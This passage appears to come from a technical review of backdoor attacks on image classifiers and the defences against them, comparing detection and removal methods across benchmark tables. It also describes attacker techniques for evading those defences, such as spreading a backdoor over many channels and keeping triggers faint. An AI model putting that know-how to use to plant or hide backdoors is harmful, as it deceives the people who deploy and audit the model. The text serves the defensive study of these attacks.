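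Total pixel change and TUP have a clear negative correlation. Part of it follows from TUP's definition, because the formula divides by the change in a clean model's channel activations, which is small for a faint trigger. TAC has no such division, but at the 5% rate it was also higher for the two invisible triggers, WaNet and BppAttack, than for BadNets and Blend on all four datasets. This fits Xu and colleagues' conjecture that a network has to amplify a faint trigger to change the label.

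Tajalli and colleagues also ran ten defences on CIFAR-10 and Imagenette to see whether these traces matter in practice. After adjusting for the dataset and for attack success before the defence, they found that attacks with small traces in the input tended to evade mainly the defences that examine the input. The same pattern held for features and weights. No single measure predicted the outcome for every defence. A claim that an attack is stealthy therefore has to specify whether it is stealthy in the input, the features or the weights.

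### How much depends on the settings

The same study shows that these attacks work better in some settings than in others. The table gives attack success on ResNet18 at two poisoning rates. The higher rate is always 5%. The lower is 0.3%, except for WaNet and BppAttack on CIFAR-10, where the researchers used 2% because networks have difficulty learning such faint triggers from few examples.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | Imagenette |
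|---|---|---|---|---|
| WaNet | 98.5% / 95.3% | 99.8% / 91.7% | 99.9% / 87.9% | 97.2% / 61.0% |
| BppAttack | 99.8% / 69.5% | 99.9% / 88.0% | 98.4% / 4.7% | 73.6% / 1.0% |
| Adaptive-Blend | 53.9% / 87.9% | 90.6% / 82.0% | 96.4% / 81.6% | 94.9% / 54.4% |

BppAttack needs a high poisoning rate to work reliably. On CIFAR-10, its success rate falls from 99.8% to 69.5% when the poisoning rate drops from 5% to 2%, and at 0.3% it fails altogether on the two datasets with larger images. The original paper reported success rates of almost 100%, but it assumed an attacker with full control of the training, who has no reason to keep the poisoning rate low.

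Adaptive-Blend became weaker with more poison on CIFAR-10. Adaptive-Patch dropped even further, from 92.2% at the lower poisoning rate to 30.1% at the higher one. A higher rate also adds more regularisation samples, which weaken the backdoor, but this cannot fully explain the drops because both attacks became stronger with more poison on the other three datasets. The study trained only one Adaptive-Blend model for each setting, so the 53.9% could partly reflect an unlucky run.

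WaNet's success rate depends on the random seed. When Tajalli and colleagues retrained four attacks on CIFAR-10 at a 5% poisoning rate with new seeds, the success rates of BadNets, Blend and BppAttack each varied by less than half a percentage point, while WaNet's ranged from 63.6% to 99.8%. Nguyen and Tran had found almost no variation across eight WaNet models, but they used their own training procedure and changed the warping field from model to model.

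### Why a failed backdoor can look stealthy

If a network never learns to respond to the trigger, a triggered picture of a dog has the same features as an ordinary one, and no channel reacts unusually. Most of the measures then detect very little, so a failed backdoor can look almost perfectly hidden. On Imagenette, for example, BppAttack at the 0.3% rate worked on just 1% of triggered pictures. Its DSWD was 0.04 and its TAC 0.39, compared with 1.34 and 59.2 at the 5% rate.

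Partial failure has a milder effect. TUP was 5.5 and 6.6 in the two WaNet runs with the weakest backdoors, compared with 8.9 to 9.6 in the others. On CIFAR-10, Adaptive-Blend's DSWD was 1.15 in the model where the attack worked only about half the time and 2.10 in the one where it succeeded on 87.9% of pictures.

Tajalli and colleagues checked whether failed attacks had produced their main results by removing the 15 models with success rates below 60%, and then all 25 below 80%. In each place, the same attack still left the smallest traces. But the stricter filter left only one of the eight Adaptive-Patch models, so they retrained it 14 times with different seeds and target classes. All 15 of these models had success rates of at least 71.5% and silhouette scores between 0.02 and 0.20. The lowest score among 28 BadNets, Blend, WaNet and BppAttack models was 0.37. DSWD, which compares test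 pictures and so includes the stronger test trigger, did not clearly separate Adaptive-Patch from the others. An adaptive attack can therefore succeed while hiding its training pictures in the features, at least on CIFAR-10.

The results for other network designs need the same caution. The table gives attack success and DSWD on CIFAR-10.

| Attack | ResNet18 | VGG16 | Small vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
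| BadNets | 100% / 2.01 | 100% / 2.78 | 100% / 2.72 |
| Blend | 99.8% / 2.05 | 99.7% / 2.71 | 99.0% / 2.64 |
| WaNet | 98.5% / 1.83 | 99.4% / 1.98 | 22.1% / 0.29 |
| BppAttack | 99.8% / 1.91 | 59.5% / 1.17 | 3.5% / 0.02 |
| Adaptive-Blend | 53.9% / 1.15 | 64.6% / 1.28 | 83.5% / 1.20 |

A transformer divides a picture into patches and learns how they relate, instead of sliding small filters across it as a convolutional network does. On the transformer tested, WaNet and BppAttack had the lowest DSWD values of all because they mostly failed. Adaptive-Blend worked better there than on either convolutional network, and its DSWD was less than half of Blend's. Its silhouette score was also lower than Blend's, at 0.296 against 0.433.

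UCLC and TAC are defined for convolutional channels, so the study has no weight measurements for the transformer. Without any attack, the transformer's clean accuracy was only 80.6%, compared with 94.7% for ResNet18, so it is hard to tell whether WaNet and BppAttack fail on transformers in general or only on small ones trained from scratch.

### How researchers test defences

Reported results for defences also depend on the chosen tests. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences from 2018 to 2025, nearly all from nine leading conferences on AI and security. Tajalli and Picek worked on both this review and the measurement study, so the two are not fully independent.

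More than 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% on ImageNet-1K, which has over a million images in 1,000 classes. BadNets and Blend were the most common test attacks, and none of the five most common was newer than 2021. Only 9 of the 183 papers measured how stealthy their test attacks were. About 5% reported how long the defence takes to run, and most did not discuss how the defence affects a model without a backdoor.

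The review is less consistent about adaptive attacks, which an attacker designs with knowledge of the defence. According to its introduction, researchers almost never test against them, but by its own count about 58% of the papers considered such an attacker. Some of those tests may have been weak, but that is a different criticism.

Abad and colleagues then re-tested 15 defences (16 according to the abstract) against BadNets, Blend, WaNet, Narcissus and AdvDoor, which uses a single pattern computed to mislead a model on many pictures. They used MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K, four network designs and poisoning rates from 0.5% to 20%. The successful runs alone took more than 170 days of computing time.

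WaNet was often weak even without a defence. The table gives average clean accuracy and attack success with no defence applied, and the clean accuracy of an unattacked model in brackets.

| Network | MNIST | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 76.8% (99.1%) / 99.9% | 69.0% (79.1%) / 45.3% | 69.1% (69.6%) / 68.1% |
| ResNet-18 | 98.8% (98.9%) / 56.4% | 67.1% (76.9%) / 47.9% | 63.8% (57.7%) / 49.0% |
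| VGG-19 | 97.8% (99.0%) / 99.3% | 51.7% (72.4%) / 34.2% | 67.6% (67.7%) / 49.1% |
| ViT-B/16 | 97.7% (98.1%) / 54.4% | 90.6% (91.1%) / 45.5% | 82.1% (82.4%) / 47.9% |

On CIFAR-100 with ResNet-18, WaNet's average success rate was 47.9%, although Tajalli and colleagues measured over 90% on the same dataset and architecture at poisoning rates of both 0.3% and 5%. Poisoning rates alone are unlikely to explain the gap. One possible reason is that Abad and colleagues did not use the same division of control between attacker and defender throughout. Several of the re-tested defences assume that the defender trains the model, which would take away the control that WaNet was designed to have.

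WaNet worked about as well on ViT-B/16, a larger transformer (last row), as on ResNet-18. ViT-B/16 was almost certainly pretrained, given its clean accuracy of 91.1% on CIFAR-100. WaNet's failure on the small transformer may therefore have more to do with that model than with transformers in general.

On MNIST, two defences worked about as well against WaNet as against the older attacks. Neural Attention Distillation and PDB, which plants the defender's own harmless backdoor to override the attacker's, left attack success at roughly 10% to 18% and clean accuracy at 92% to 99%. I-BAU, which searches for changes that mislead the model and trains it to ignore them, could reduce WaNet's success further but lowered accuracy more.

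On ImageNet-1K, only Metasift, which searches the suspect training data for a clean subset, worked well. Against WaNet, BadNets and Blend, it kept the attack success rate at or below 0.7%, with clean accuracy of about 71%. Because it requires the training data, a buyer who has only the finished model cannot use it.

Metasift did far worse on the smaller dataset. The next table shows attack success and clean accuracy after the defence at a 5% poisoning rate, averaged over the attacks and networks that produced results.

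| Defence | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Attention Distillation | 20.5% / 61.8% | 50.0% / 0.1% |
| PDB | 22.0% / 62.2% | no result |
| I-BAU | 25.9% / 38.6% | 4.4% / 1.7% |
| Metasift | 47.5% / 12.2% | 0.5% / 71.1% |
| Spectral Signatures | 79.6% / 55.0% | 97.7% / 15.5% |

Neural Attention Distillation was among the best defences on CIFAR-100 but destroyed the model on ImageNet-1K. Careful users could probably get better results than these, because Abad and colleagues ran every defence with its default settings, which its designers may have chosen for small images. They acknowledge this limitation, but a defender who doesn't know whether there is an attack, or which one, has little information to guide tuning.

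The defences also reduced accuracy on models that had not been attacked. Unattacked CIFAR-100 models averaged 79.9% accuracy across the four networks, but 68.3% after Neural Attention Distillation and 12.6% after Metasift. When a BadNets attack at the 0.5% rate was repeated ten times, attack success after the defence varied strongly between runs for more than half of the defences, so a single good result is weak evidence that a defence works.

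### BackdoorBench's common protocol

A shared code base removes some of these differences. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes the expanded version of the software library from which Tajalli and colleagues took their WaNet and BppAttack code, which contains 20 attacks and 32 defences. The journal version, published in August 2025, reports 11,492 pairings of an attack with a defence on four datasets and four network designs.

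The benchmark scores each pairing with a defence effectiveness rate:

(drop in attack success − drop in clean accuracy + 1) / 2

If attack success or clean accuracy rises, its drop counts as zero. A defence that does nothing scores 0.5, and one that removes a perfect backdoor without reducing clean accuracy scores 1. When Wang and colleagues applied Neural Attention Distillation to BppAttack on CIFAR-10, attack success fell by 87.8 percentage points and clean accuracy by 55.4. The score is (0.878 − 0.554 + 1) / 2, or 0.66, which is better than doing nothing even though the model lost most of its clean accuracy. A weak backdoor also limits the score. If an attack succeeds only 40% of the time, no defence can score above 0.7 against it, so the attack may look more resistant than it is.

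WaNet and BppAttack were generally weaker on VGG19 than on a ResNet or on ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional design. To find the cause, Wu and colleagues identified the pictures that excite each neuron most and counted how many carry a trigger. On VGG19 the share was sometimes low even in the last layers, so no neuron reliably detected the trigger. They suggest that residual connections, shortcuts that carry a layer's input past it unchanged, amplify the backdoor, and VGG lacks them. These connections cannot be the only factor, because both attacks failed on the small vision transformer even though it has them, and WaNet reached 99.4% on VGG16 without them.

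Wu and colleagues also measured how sharply a model's error rises when its weights change slightly. On clean pictures, the error rose fairly slowly for most backdoored models but steeply for WaNet's, with a curvature of 176.2 in the steepest direction. At that curvature, moving the weights by 0.1 in that direction would raise the error by about ½ × 176.2 × 0.1², or 0.88. They conclude that a backdoor can affect how a network learns its ordinary task. This may help explain why WaNet sometimes lowers clean accuracy noticeably. Tajalli and colleagues measured a drop from 93.5% to 88.9% on VGG16 and, at the 0.3% rate, from 87.7% to 79.1% on Imagenette.

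The poisoning rate that works best for an attacker depends on the defence. Against defences that retrain a finished model on clean pictures, including Fine-Pruning and Neural Attention Distillation, attack success on CIFAR-10 tended to rise with the poisoning rate and then fall sharply. Wu and colleagues suggest that a heavily poisoned model fits clean pictures less well, so retraining changes its weights more. Against methods that filter the training data, attack success tended to increase with the rate because more poisoned pictures got past the filter. A test at a single rate can therefore favour either the attack or the defence.

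Blend, an attack from 2017, was hard for most defences in the benchmark to remove on all four datasets, while most handled BadNets easily. Blend's overlay is much easier to see than WaNet's warp or BppAttack's missing shades, so a trigger's visibility is a poor predictor of whether defences can remove its backdoor.

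## Defences that examine the weights

If a network has to amplify a faint trigger to change the label, some of its channels are likely to be unusually sensitive. In most backdoored networks, a few channels produce much of this amplification. A defender who has the weights can look for those channels without knowing the trigger.

### Why a few channels stand out

*Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness* (Zheng, Tang and colleagues, 2022) introduced two measures, TAC and UCLC. TAC measures a channel's response to the trigger, so only someone who has the trigger can compute it. UCLC is an upper bound on how much the channel can amplify any change in the picture. In a ResNet-18 with a BadNets backdoor, the two were strongly correlated, and most channels with extremely high TAC also had an abnormally high UCLC.

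For each of ten established attacks, Xu and colleagues switched off every channel whose TAC exceeded some threshold. In each case, they found a threshold that removed the backdoor and kept clean accuracy high. A victim could not do this without the trigger, but the result shows that these backdoors and the ordinary task depend on largely different channels.

### Pruning sensitive channels and neurons

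Zheng and colleagues' defence, Channel Lipschitzness Pruning (CLP), uses UCLC to guess which channels have a high TAC. UCLC multiplies the amplification by a channel's own weights by the amplification in all earlier layers. The second factor is the same for every channel in a layer, so CLP compares only the first. It switches off any channel whose value exceeds

μ + u × s

where μ and s are the mean and standard deviation over the layer. With a mean of 2, a standard deviation of 0.4 and u = 3, the setting for CIFAR-10, CLP removes the channels above 3.2. It needs no pictures and took less than three seconds on an ordinary processor.

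The best threshold u depends on the network. Zheng and colleagues found that values between 3 and 4 usually worked, but the best value for VGG-16 was about 9. As they lowered u, attack success generally fell before clean accuracy did. A defender with some clean pictures could therefore lower u until clean accuracy begins to drop.

Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, test sensitivity by disturbing the network itself. Their method, ANP, multiplies each neuron's weights and bias by factors close to 1. An optimiser chooses these factors to cause as many errors as possible on clean pictures. Suppose a backdoor neuron receives a weighted input of 2.0 on a clean picture and has a bias of −2.1. The sum is −0.1, so the neuron outputs 0. If the weights grow by 20% and the bias shrinks by 20%, the sum becomes 2.4 − 1.68 = 0.72, and the neuron activates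 without a trigger. In backdoored models, such changes caused most of the misclassified pictures to be assigned to the target class. A clean model made fewer errors under the same changes, and far fewer of them were assignments to that class.

ANP then gives each neuron a mask between 0 and 1 that scales its weights, and adjusts the masks to minimise

α × (error with the masks) + (1 − α) × (worst error with the masks and the disturbance)

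The first term protects clean accuracy, and the second lowers the masks of neurons that cause errors when disturbed. ANP then removes the neurons with the smallest masks. A ResNet-18 has 4,810 neurons but 11 million weights, so a few pictures are enough to fit the masks. With 500 clean CIFAR-10 pictures, Wu and Wang reduced Blend's attack success from 100% to 0.5%, while clean accuracy fell by 1.4 percentage points.

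### Fine-tuning that disturbs large weights

Fine-tuning, or training the finished model further on clean pictures, can change every weight but often changes the backdoor very little. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, fine-tuned a model with a Blend backdoor for 100 epochs on 5% of the clean training data. Attack success fell only from 97.7% to 82.2%. The gradients were tiny because the model already classified those pictures well. They were no larger for the backdoor neurons than for the others.

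Their alternative, FT-SAM, relies on the observation that backdoor neurons often have large weights. At each step it finds a small change to the weights that would raise the error on clean pictures, computes the gradient at the changed weights, and uses that gradient to update the original ones. The change to weight wᵢ is proportional to

wᵢ² gᵢ

where gᵢ is the ordinary gradient. If two weights have the same gradient, a weight of 3 therefore moves nine times as far as a weight of 1. This disturbs the backdoor neurons most, and the training that follows alters them. For the same Blend model, FT-SAM reduced attack success to 4.9% with a clean accuracy of 92.4%, about the same as after ordinary fine-tuning.

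### The 2025 tests of established attacks

Xu and colleagues ran these three defences and six other repair methods against 12 attacks on a CIFAR-10 ResNet18, with a default poisoning rate of 5%. Most methods could use 1% of the training data as clean pictures, while Fine-Pruning and BTI-DBF(U) could use 5% and CLP used none. The attacks did not include Wasserstein Backdoor. The closest was SSDT (2024), which adds terms to the training loss to obscure the difference between triggered and clean pictures. Its trigger varies from picture to picture and works only on chosen source classes.

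Three of the other methods have not been described yet. RNP makes the model unlearn and then relearn clean images to expose neurons that the ordinary task does not need. FST fine-tunes the model while pushing it away from its original weights. BTI-DBF(U) reconstructs a trigger with a generator and trains the model to ignore it. Each table cell gives clean accuracy and attack success.

| Defence | WaNet | BppAttack | Adaptive-Blend | SSDT |
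|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.6% / 99.4% | 94.2% / 99.9% | 92.7% / 99.7% | 93.7% / 90.3% |
| Fine-Pruning | 93.0% / 4.6% | 93.4% / 18.9% | 92.1% / 95.5% | 93.4% / 0.8% |
| ANP | 91.1% / 0.5% | 93.0% / 3.0% | 86.5% / 67.7% | 93.9% / 0.6% |
| CLP | 91.5% / 2.1% | 93.4% / 1.9% | 92.5% / 99.6% | 93.7% / 1.2% |
| RNP | 92.9% / 3.2% | 92.2% / 5.8% | 78.6% / 1.6% | 94.0% / 3.3% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 91.1% / 1.0% | 91.4% / 3.4% | 92.4% / 98.7% | 93.7% / 0.7% |
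| FT-SAM | 90.9% / 1.0% | 91.4% / 1.0% | 91.2% / 22.4% | 93.2% / 0.6% |
| I-BAU | 88.0% / 0.8% | 92.1% / 6.5% | 85.4% / 37.3% | 90.3% / 3.1% |
| FST | 92.2% / 0.0% | 93.2% / 26.8% | 90.9% / 1.2% | 92.9% / 0.2% |
| BTI-DBF(U) | 90.3% / 4.9% | 90.6% / 2.7% | 89.2% / 7.1% | 90.8% / 1.4% |

All nine methods reduced WaNet's attack success to below 5%, and seven reduced BppAttack's to below 7%. Both attacks had resisted Fine-Pruning in their original papers, but those tests only removed neurons and skipped the retraining that completes the method. Fine-Pruning's effect here probably came mostly from that retraining, since ordinary fine-tuning alone almost eliminated both backdoors.

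The visible triggers were harder to remove. After the four pruning methods, attack success averaged 33.9% for BadNets and 39.7% for Blend, compared with 2.6% for WaNet and 7.4% for BppAttack. This fits the idea that a faint trigger depends more on a few highly sensitive channels.

Adaptive-Blend is a partial exception. CLP hardly changed its clean accuracy or attack success, so it evidently missed the channels responsible for the backdoor. This fits the unremarkable UCLC that Tajalli and colleagues measured for the attack at the 5% rate. Only FST and BTI-DBF(U) brought attack success below 10% without lowering accuracy by more than four percentage points. However, these tests used a 5% poisoning rate, about eight times the rate in Qi and colleagues' main test, and the backdoor was much stronger than theirs, which had 76.5% attack success. The results may not apply to that weaker version.

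Xu and colleagues conclude that at least one weight-based defence defeats each of the 12 attacks. But a defender does not know which attack to expect, and so needs a single defence that works against all of them. FT-SAM came closest, keeping the success rate of every attack to at most 24.0% while reducing clean accuracy by no more than three percentage points. However, a trigger that works on one picture in five is still useful to an attacker who can try several times.

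The larger tests used GTSRB with the same network and 200 ImageNet classes with InceptionNeXt, a newer convolutional design. They did not include Adaptive-Blend.

| Dataset and attack | No defence | FT-SAM | I-BAU | CLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB, WaNet | 98.7% / 99.8% | 92.2% / 0.5% | 91.3% / 0.0% | 90.1% / 18.1% |
| GTSRB, BppAttack | 98.7% / 99.9% | 91.3% / 0.0% | 92.6% / 0.2% | 97.2% / 2.3% |
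| GTSRB, SSDT | 96.0% / 77.8% | 93.1% / 0.0% | 90.8% / 0.0% | 94.7% / 19.3% |
| ImageNet, WaNet | 81.2% / 100.0% | 80.4% / 0.7% | 75.7% / 47.3% | 77.2% / 99.8% |
| ImageNet, BppAttack | 81.4% / 92.7% | 79.4% / 1.1% | 76.5% / 3.2% | 80.1% / 2.3% |
| ImageNet, SSDT | 75.5% / 100% | 78.2% / 76.0% | 76.3% / 22.0% | 76.0% / 94.0% |

FT-SAM again removed WaNet and BppAttack, but on GTSRB the repaired WaNet model misclassified six times as many clean signs as before. On ImageNet, FT-SAM's default settings would have reduced clean accuracy to 46.5%, so the researchers shortened the training. Every method had removed SSDT on CIFAR-10, but it survived FT-SAM and CLP on ImageNet. SSDT's ImageNet success rates are all multiples of 2%, which suggests they come from the 50 test pictures of a single source class and are therefore imprecise.

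Results for the same attack and defence also differ between studies. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues, 2025) runs several of these defences before presenting its own. The next table compares results for WaNet on CIFAR-10.

| Defence | Zhu and colleagues | Zheng and colleagues | Xu and colleagues | Iwahana and colleagues |
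|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANP | 93.2% / 1.5% | 94.1% / 0.5% | 91.1% / 0.5% | 92.7% / 1.5% |
| CLP | – | 94.1% / 0.6% | 91.5% / 2.1% | 10.2% / 100% |
| RNP | – | – | 92.9% / 3.2% | 93.4% / 87.8% |
| FT-SAM | 92.9% / 1.0% | – | 90.9% / 1.0% | 92.6% / 1.3% |

ANP and FT-SAM gave similar results each time. In the last study, CLP ruined the model, which then probably assigned almost every picture to the target class. ANP was less reliable on TinyImageNet, where WaNet still succeeded on at least 87% of triggered pictures after ANP was applied, according to both Zheng and colleagues and Iwahana and colleagues.

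### Removing a backdoor without detecting it

A buyer can apply these repairs to every model without first checking for a backdoor, but Abad and colleagues found that the repairs can make clean models less accurate.

The buyer also cannot check whether the repair worked, because measuring attack success requires the trigger, so variation between runs is a practical problem. In *TARE* (2026), a study of the drawbacks of backdoor defences, ANP met the standard for removing Blend with six of eight random seeds, I-BAU met it with five, and ordinary fine-tuning never did.

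A repair that disables the original trigger may leave other ways to activate the backdoor. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) repaired a WaNet model with BAN, which uses noise on the neurons to expose a backdoor. The original trigger then worked on 8.6% of CIFAR-10 pictures, but alternative triggers computed for the repaired model worked on 82.0%. After Neural Attention Distillation, the rates were 10.4% and 68.1%. Computed changes to pictures can also mislead a network that never had a backdoor, so these rates alone do not show how much of the original backdoor remains.

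### Reconstructing the trigger's effect on the features

In November 2025, Iwahana and colleagues published a method that combines detection and repair. It first identifies the target class, then trains the model to resist the trigger's effect on the features. It does not reconstruct the trigger, so the trigger's appearance in the image doesn't matter.

For each class k, the method looks for the smallest vector s that moves every clean picture into that class when added to its features. With hᵢ for the features of picture i and wₖ for the last layer's weights for class k, it minimises

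½‖s‖², subject to (wₖ − wⱼ) · (hᵢ + s) ≥ 0 for every other class j and every picture i

For example, suppose there are only two classes, k and j, and wₖ − wⱼ has length 3. If the clean picture furthest from class k scores 9 points lower for k than for j, the smallest vector has length 9 / 3 = 3. Only the furthest picture matters for each rival class, so with 2,500 clean CIFAR-10 pictures, 22,500 conditions reduce to nine, and a standard solver can find the exact answer.

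Training on triggered pictures tends to move the target class's boundary closer to the clean pictures, so the vector for that class should be unusually short. The method scores each class by subtracting the mean length over all classes from the length of its vector, then dividing by the standard deviation. It flags classes that score below −2 on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, or below −3.5 on TinyImageNet, where even a clean model had a class at −2.45. WaNet's target class scored −2.91 on CIFAR-10, close to −3, the lowest possible score for a single outlier among ten classes. If two of the ten were target classes with equally short vectors, neither could score below −2, so the test would miss both. Iwahana and colleagues leave models with several target classes to future work.

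The repair fine-tunes the model to give each clean picture its correct label, both with and without the target class's vector added to the picture's features. The tests covered only WaNet among the four stealthy attacks, but they also included LIRA, the attack from which Wasserstein Backdoor takes its trigger generator.

| Dataset and network | WaNet: before | WaNet: after | LIRA: before | LIRA: after |
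|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 93.4% / 99.6% | 92.4% / 0.5% | 94.3% / 100.0% | 92.8% / 0.1% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 92.8% / 98.9% | 90.1% / 0.7% | 91.4% / 100% | 88.6% / 0.1% |
| GTSRB, ResNet-18 | 94.0% / 97.1% | 95.6% / 0.0% | 94.0% / 99.9% | 92.8% / 0.0% |
| TinyImageNet, ResNet-18 | 62.4% / 99.6% | 61.4% / 0.0% | 62.2% / 100.0% | 59.8% / 0.0% |

FT-SAM also removed WaNet from the ResNet-18 models, so the new method's advantage there is mainly higher accuracy. On TinyImageNet, the new method kept 61.4% accuracy, compared with 55.2% for FT-SAM. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, FT-SAM did slightly better on average over the six attacks tested.

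Knowing the target class helps preserve accuracy. When Iwahana and colleagues used the vectors of randomly chosen classes instead, WaNet's success rate on TinyImageNet still fell to 2.4%, but clean accuracy dropped to 54.8%. The method also needs enough clean data. With only 1% of GTSRB's training set, average clean accuracy fell from 94.2% to 70.2%.

The method has not been tested on Wasserstein Backdoor, BppAttack or Adaptive-Blend. Its success against LIRA does not show that it would work on Wasserstein Backdoor, because LIRA lacks the penalty that brings triggered and clean features together.

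### Grond spreads the backdoor over many channels

Xu and colleagues designed Grond to avoid the few conspicuous channels that expose other attacks. The trigger is a faint pattern related to features that networks already use to recognise the target class, so the backdoor needs less amplification. The attacker must also control training, repeatedly looking for unusually sensitive channels, much as a defender would, and weakening them. The network can then fit the poisoned pictures only by spreading its response over many channels.

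This largely worked. On CIFAR-10, Grond's attack success never fell below 76.9% across three poisoning rates and all nine repair methods. FT-SAM was the most effective defence at each rate. On GTSRB, it reduced attack success from 95.4% to 71.8%, while I-BAU and CLP left it above 93%. On the ImageNet classes, none of these three brought it below 87%. When Xu and colleagues used the real trigger to find and remove the channels with the highest TAC, clean accuracy fell too, so the backdoor was no longer easy to separate from the ordinary task. Each of five model detectors caught at most a quarter of the Grond models.

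Some defences weakened Grond on some networks. On DenseNet121, FT-SAM reduced attack success to 16.9% in one version and 23.9% in another. I-BAU reduced it to 14.5% in one of two VGG16 versions, and FT-SAM reduced it to 2.2% in one of two versions on a small InceptionNeXt. Grond normally leaves the labels of its poisoned images unchanged, but in variants that changed them to a single target class, attack success after FT-SAM ranged from 0% to 99%. On large transformers, ordinary fine-tuning, FT-SAM and FST all left attack success above 85%.

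Grond's designers reported these results, but other work also suggests that backdoors can be made hard to remove. In *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, a backdoor tied to a direction that the model needs for its ordinary task kept a high success rate against every defence tested.

The step that weakens sensitive channels also helped other attacks survive ANP, including BadNets, Blend and Adaptive-Blend. It helped WaNet and BppAttack only slightly, which Xu and colleagues attribute to how little these triggers change the image. If they are right, the faintness that makes the two triggers hard for people to see also limits how well an attacker can hide the backdoor in the weights.

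## Newer detectors and how far they recover

Repairs can lower the accuracy of clean models, and they do not show whether a model had a backdoor. A detector that worked on faint and adaptive triggers would therefore still be valuable. Newer detectors drop some of the assumptions that the stealthy attacks broke, such as that the trigger looks the same in every picture. Some check each picture as it arrives, and others examine the model before anyone uses it.

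### Functional attribution

An attacker who controls the training can penalise unusual features, as Wasserstein Backdoor does. Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, therefore ignore the features and measure how the model's errors respond to small changes in its weights. If a network recognises two airplanes by their wings, changing the weights that detect wings affects its error on both. When the network misclassifies a triggered truck as an airplane, that result depends on other weights, so the error on the truck responds to different changes.

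The defender needs the model and some clean pictures that it handles normally. One part of these pictures guides the sampling of weights, and the other part serves as a trusted reference. The sampling starts at the trained weights w* and repeats the step

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − (ε/2)(g + γ(wₜ − w*)) + √ε · noise

where ε is the step size and g is the scaled gradient of the error on a batch of clean pictures. The term with γ pulls the weights back towards w*, and the noise keeps them moving. In the image experiments, 2,000 steps produced 2,000 slightly different networks, of which the researchers discarded the first 250.

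Each of these networks then classifies every trusted picture and the picture under test, and the defender records the losses. The test picture has no known label, so its loss measures how far each network's output is from the original model's prediction. Suppose a trusted picture of an airplane has losses of 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.4 in four of the networks. If a clean test picture has losses of 0.2, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.5, its losses have a correlation of 1 with the airplane's. A picture of a truck with the trigger added, with losses of 0.5, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.5, has a correlation of 0 with the airplane.

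The last step combines the correlations into one score:

score(x) = max over classes c of the average correlation between x and the trusted pictures of class c

A clean picture should correlate strongly with at least one class, so the detector flags pictures with low scores. The variant with the best overall results replaces the ordinary correlation with the concordance correlation coefficient, which for two series of losses is

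2σ₁₂ / (σ₁² + σ₂² + (μ₁ − μ₂)²)

where σ₁₂ is the covariance, σ₁² and σ₂² are the variances and μ₁ and μ₂ the means. If one series is exactly twice the other, the ordinary correlation is still 1. With the trusted airplane's losses above and their doubles, the concordance coefficient is only 0.4. This helps because triggered pictures tend to have higher and more variable losses when the weights change.

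### Why a backdoor should lie in flat directions

For small changes to the weights, the covariance between the losses of two pictures z and z' is approximately

∇ℓ(z)ᵀ (βH + γI)⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z')

The gradient ∇ℓ(z) shows which changes to the weights affect the loss on z most. H describes how sharply the loss on trusted pictures curves in each direction, and β sets how strongly the sampling depends on that loss. A small change to the weights causes errors on clean pictures if it is in a sharp direction, but has little effect in a flat one.

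Lyons Keenan and colleagues argue that a backdoor has to use mainly flat directions, because it would otherwise lower clean accuracy and ordinary testing would expose it. If clean pictures depended only on sharp directions and triggered ones only on flat directions, the covariance would be zero. In practice the two overlap. Detection should then still work if

R²A > 1

where R is the trusted pictures' overlap with clean test pictures divided by their overlap with triggered ones, and A is how much more strongly triggered pictures respond to the sampled changes than clean pictures do.

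They checked this on a network with about 12,500 weights, small enough to compute H in full, and gave it a Blend backdoor. It took 208 directions to account for 90% of the clean pictures' gradients and 1,605 for the triggered ones. R²A was 1.15, so the condition held narrowly. The derivation also assumes that the region around the trained weights is shaped like a simple bowl, which is not true of real networks, and its inventors offer it as geometric intuition. It may not apply to WaNet, because Wu and colleagues had found that the error of WaNet models on clean pictures curves unusually steeply, so this backdoor may also affect the sharp directions.

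### Results on WaNet and BppAttack

The comparison uses BackdoorBench's models and its effectiveness rate, which it calls the Defense Effectiveness Rating (DER). The rating weighs the drop in attack success against the drop in clean accuracy, and 0.5 means a defence did nothing. A detector only gives each picture a score, so the researchers converted its decisions into accuracies by counting every rejected clean picture as an error and every rejected triggered picture as a failed attack. If a backdoor always works and clean accuracy is 90%, a detector that rejects 90% of triggered pictures and 10% of the correctly classified clean ones has a DER of (0.90 − 0.09 + 1) / 2, or about 0.91.

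At a 5% poisoning rate, functional attribution averaged 0.93 over 25 combinations of seven attacks and four datasets. STRIP was second with 0.83. The seven attacks included WaNet and BppAttack but not Adaptive-Blend or Wasserstein Backdoor. The table gives the scores for the best overall variant. The "grouped" column is for a version that runs only once all the test images are available and also compares them with one another. The last column gives the best score among five other defences. DDE is one of the defences in BackdoorBench.

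| Attack and dataset | Functional attribution | Grouped | STRIP | TeCo | Best other defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WaNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.908 | 0.907 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.902 (ANP) |
| WaNet, CIFAR-100 | 0.903 | 0.879 | 0.599 | 0.601 | 0.944 (Neural Cleanse) |
| WaNet, GTSRB | 0.962 | 0.964 | 0.500 | 0.518 | 0.964 (DDE) |
| WaNet, TinyImageNet | 0.990 | 0.981 | 0.711 | 0.778 | 0.983 (DDE) |
| BppAttack, CIFAR-10 | 0.993 | 0.994 | 0.564 | 0.803 | 0.968 (I-BAU) |
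| BppAttack, CIFAR-100 | 0.879 | 0.982 | 0.882 | 0.920 | 0.998 (Neural Cleanse) |
| BppAttack, GTSRB | 0.994 | 0.995 | 0.977 | 0.844 | 0.994 (ANP) |
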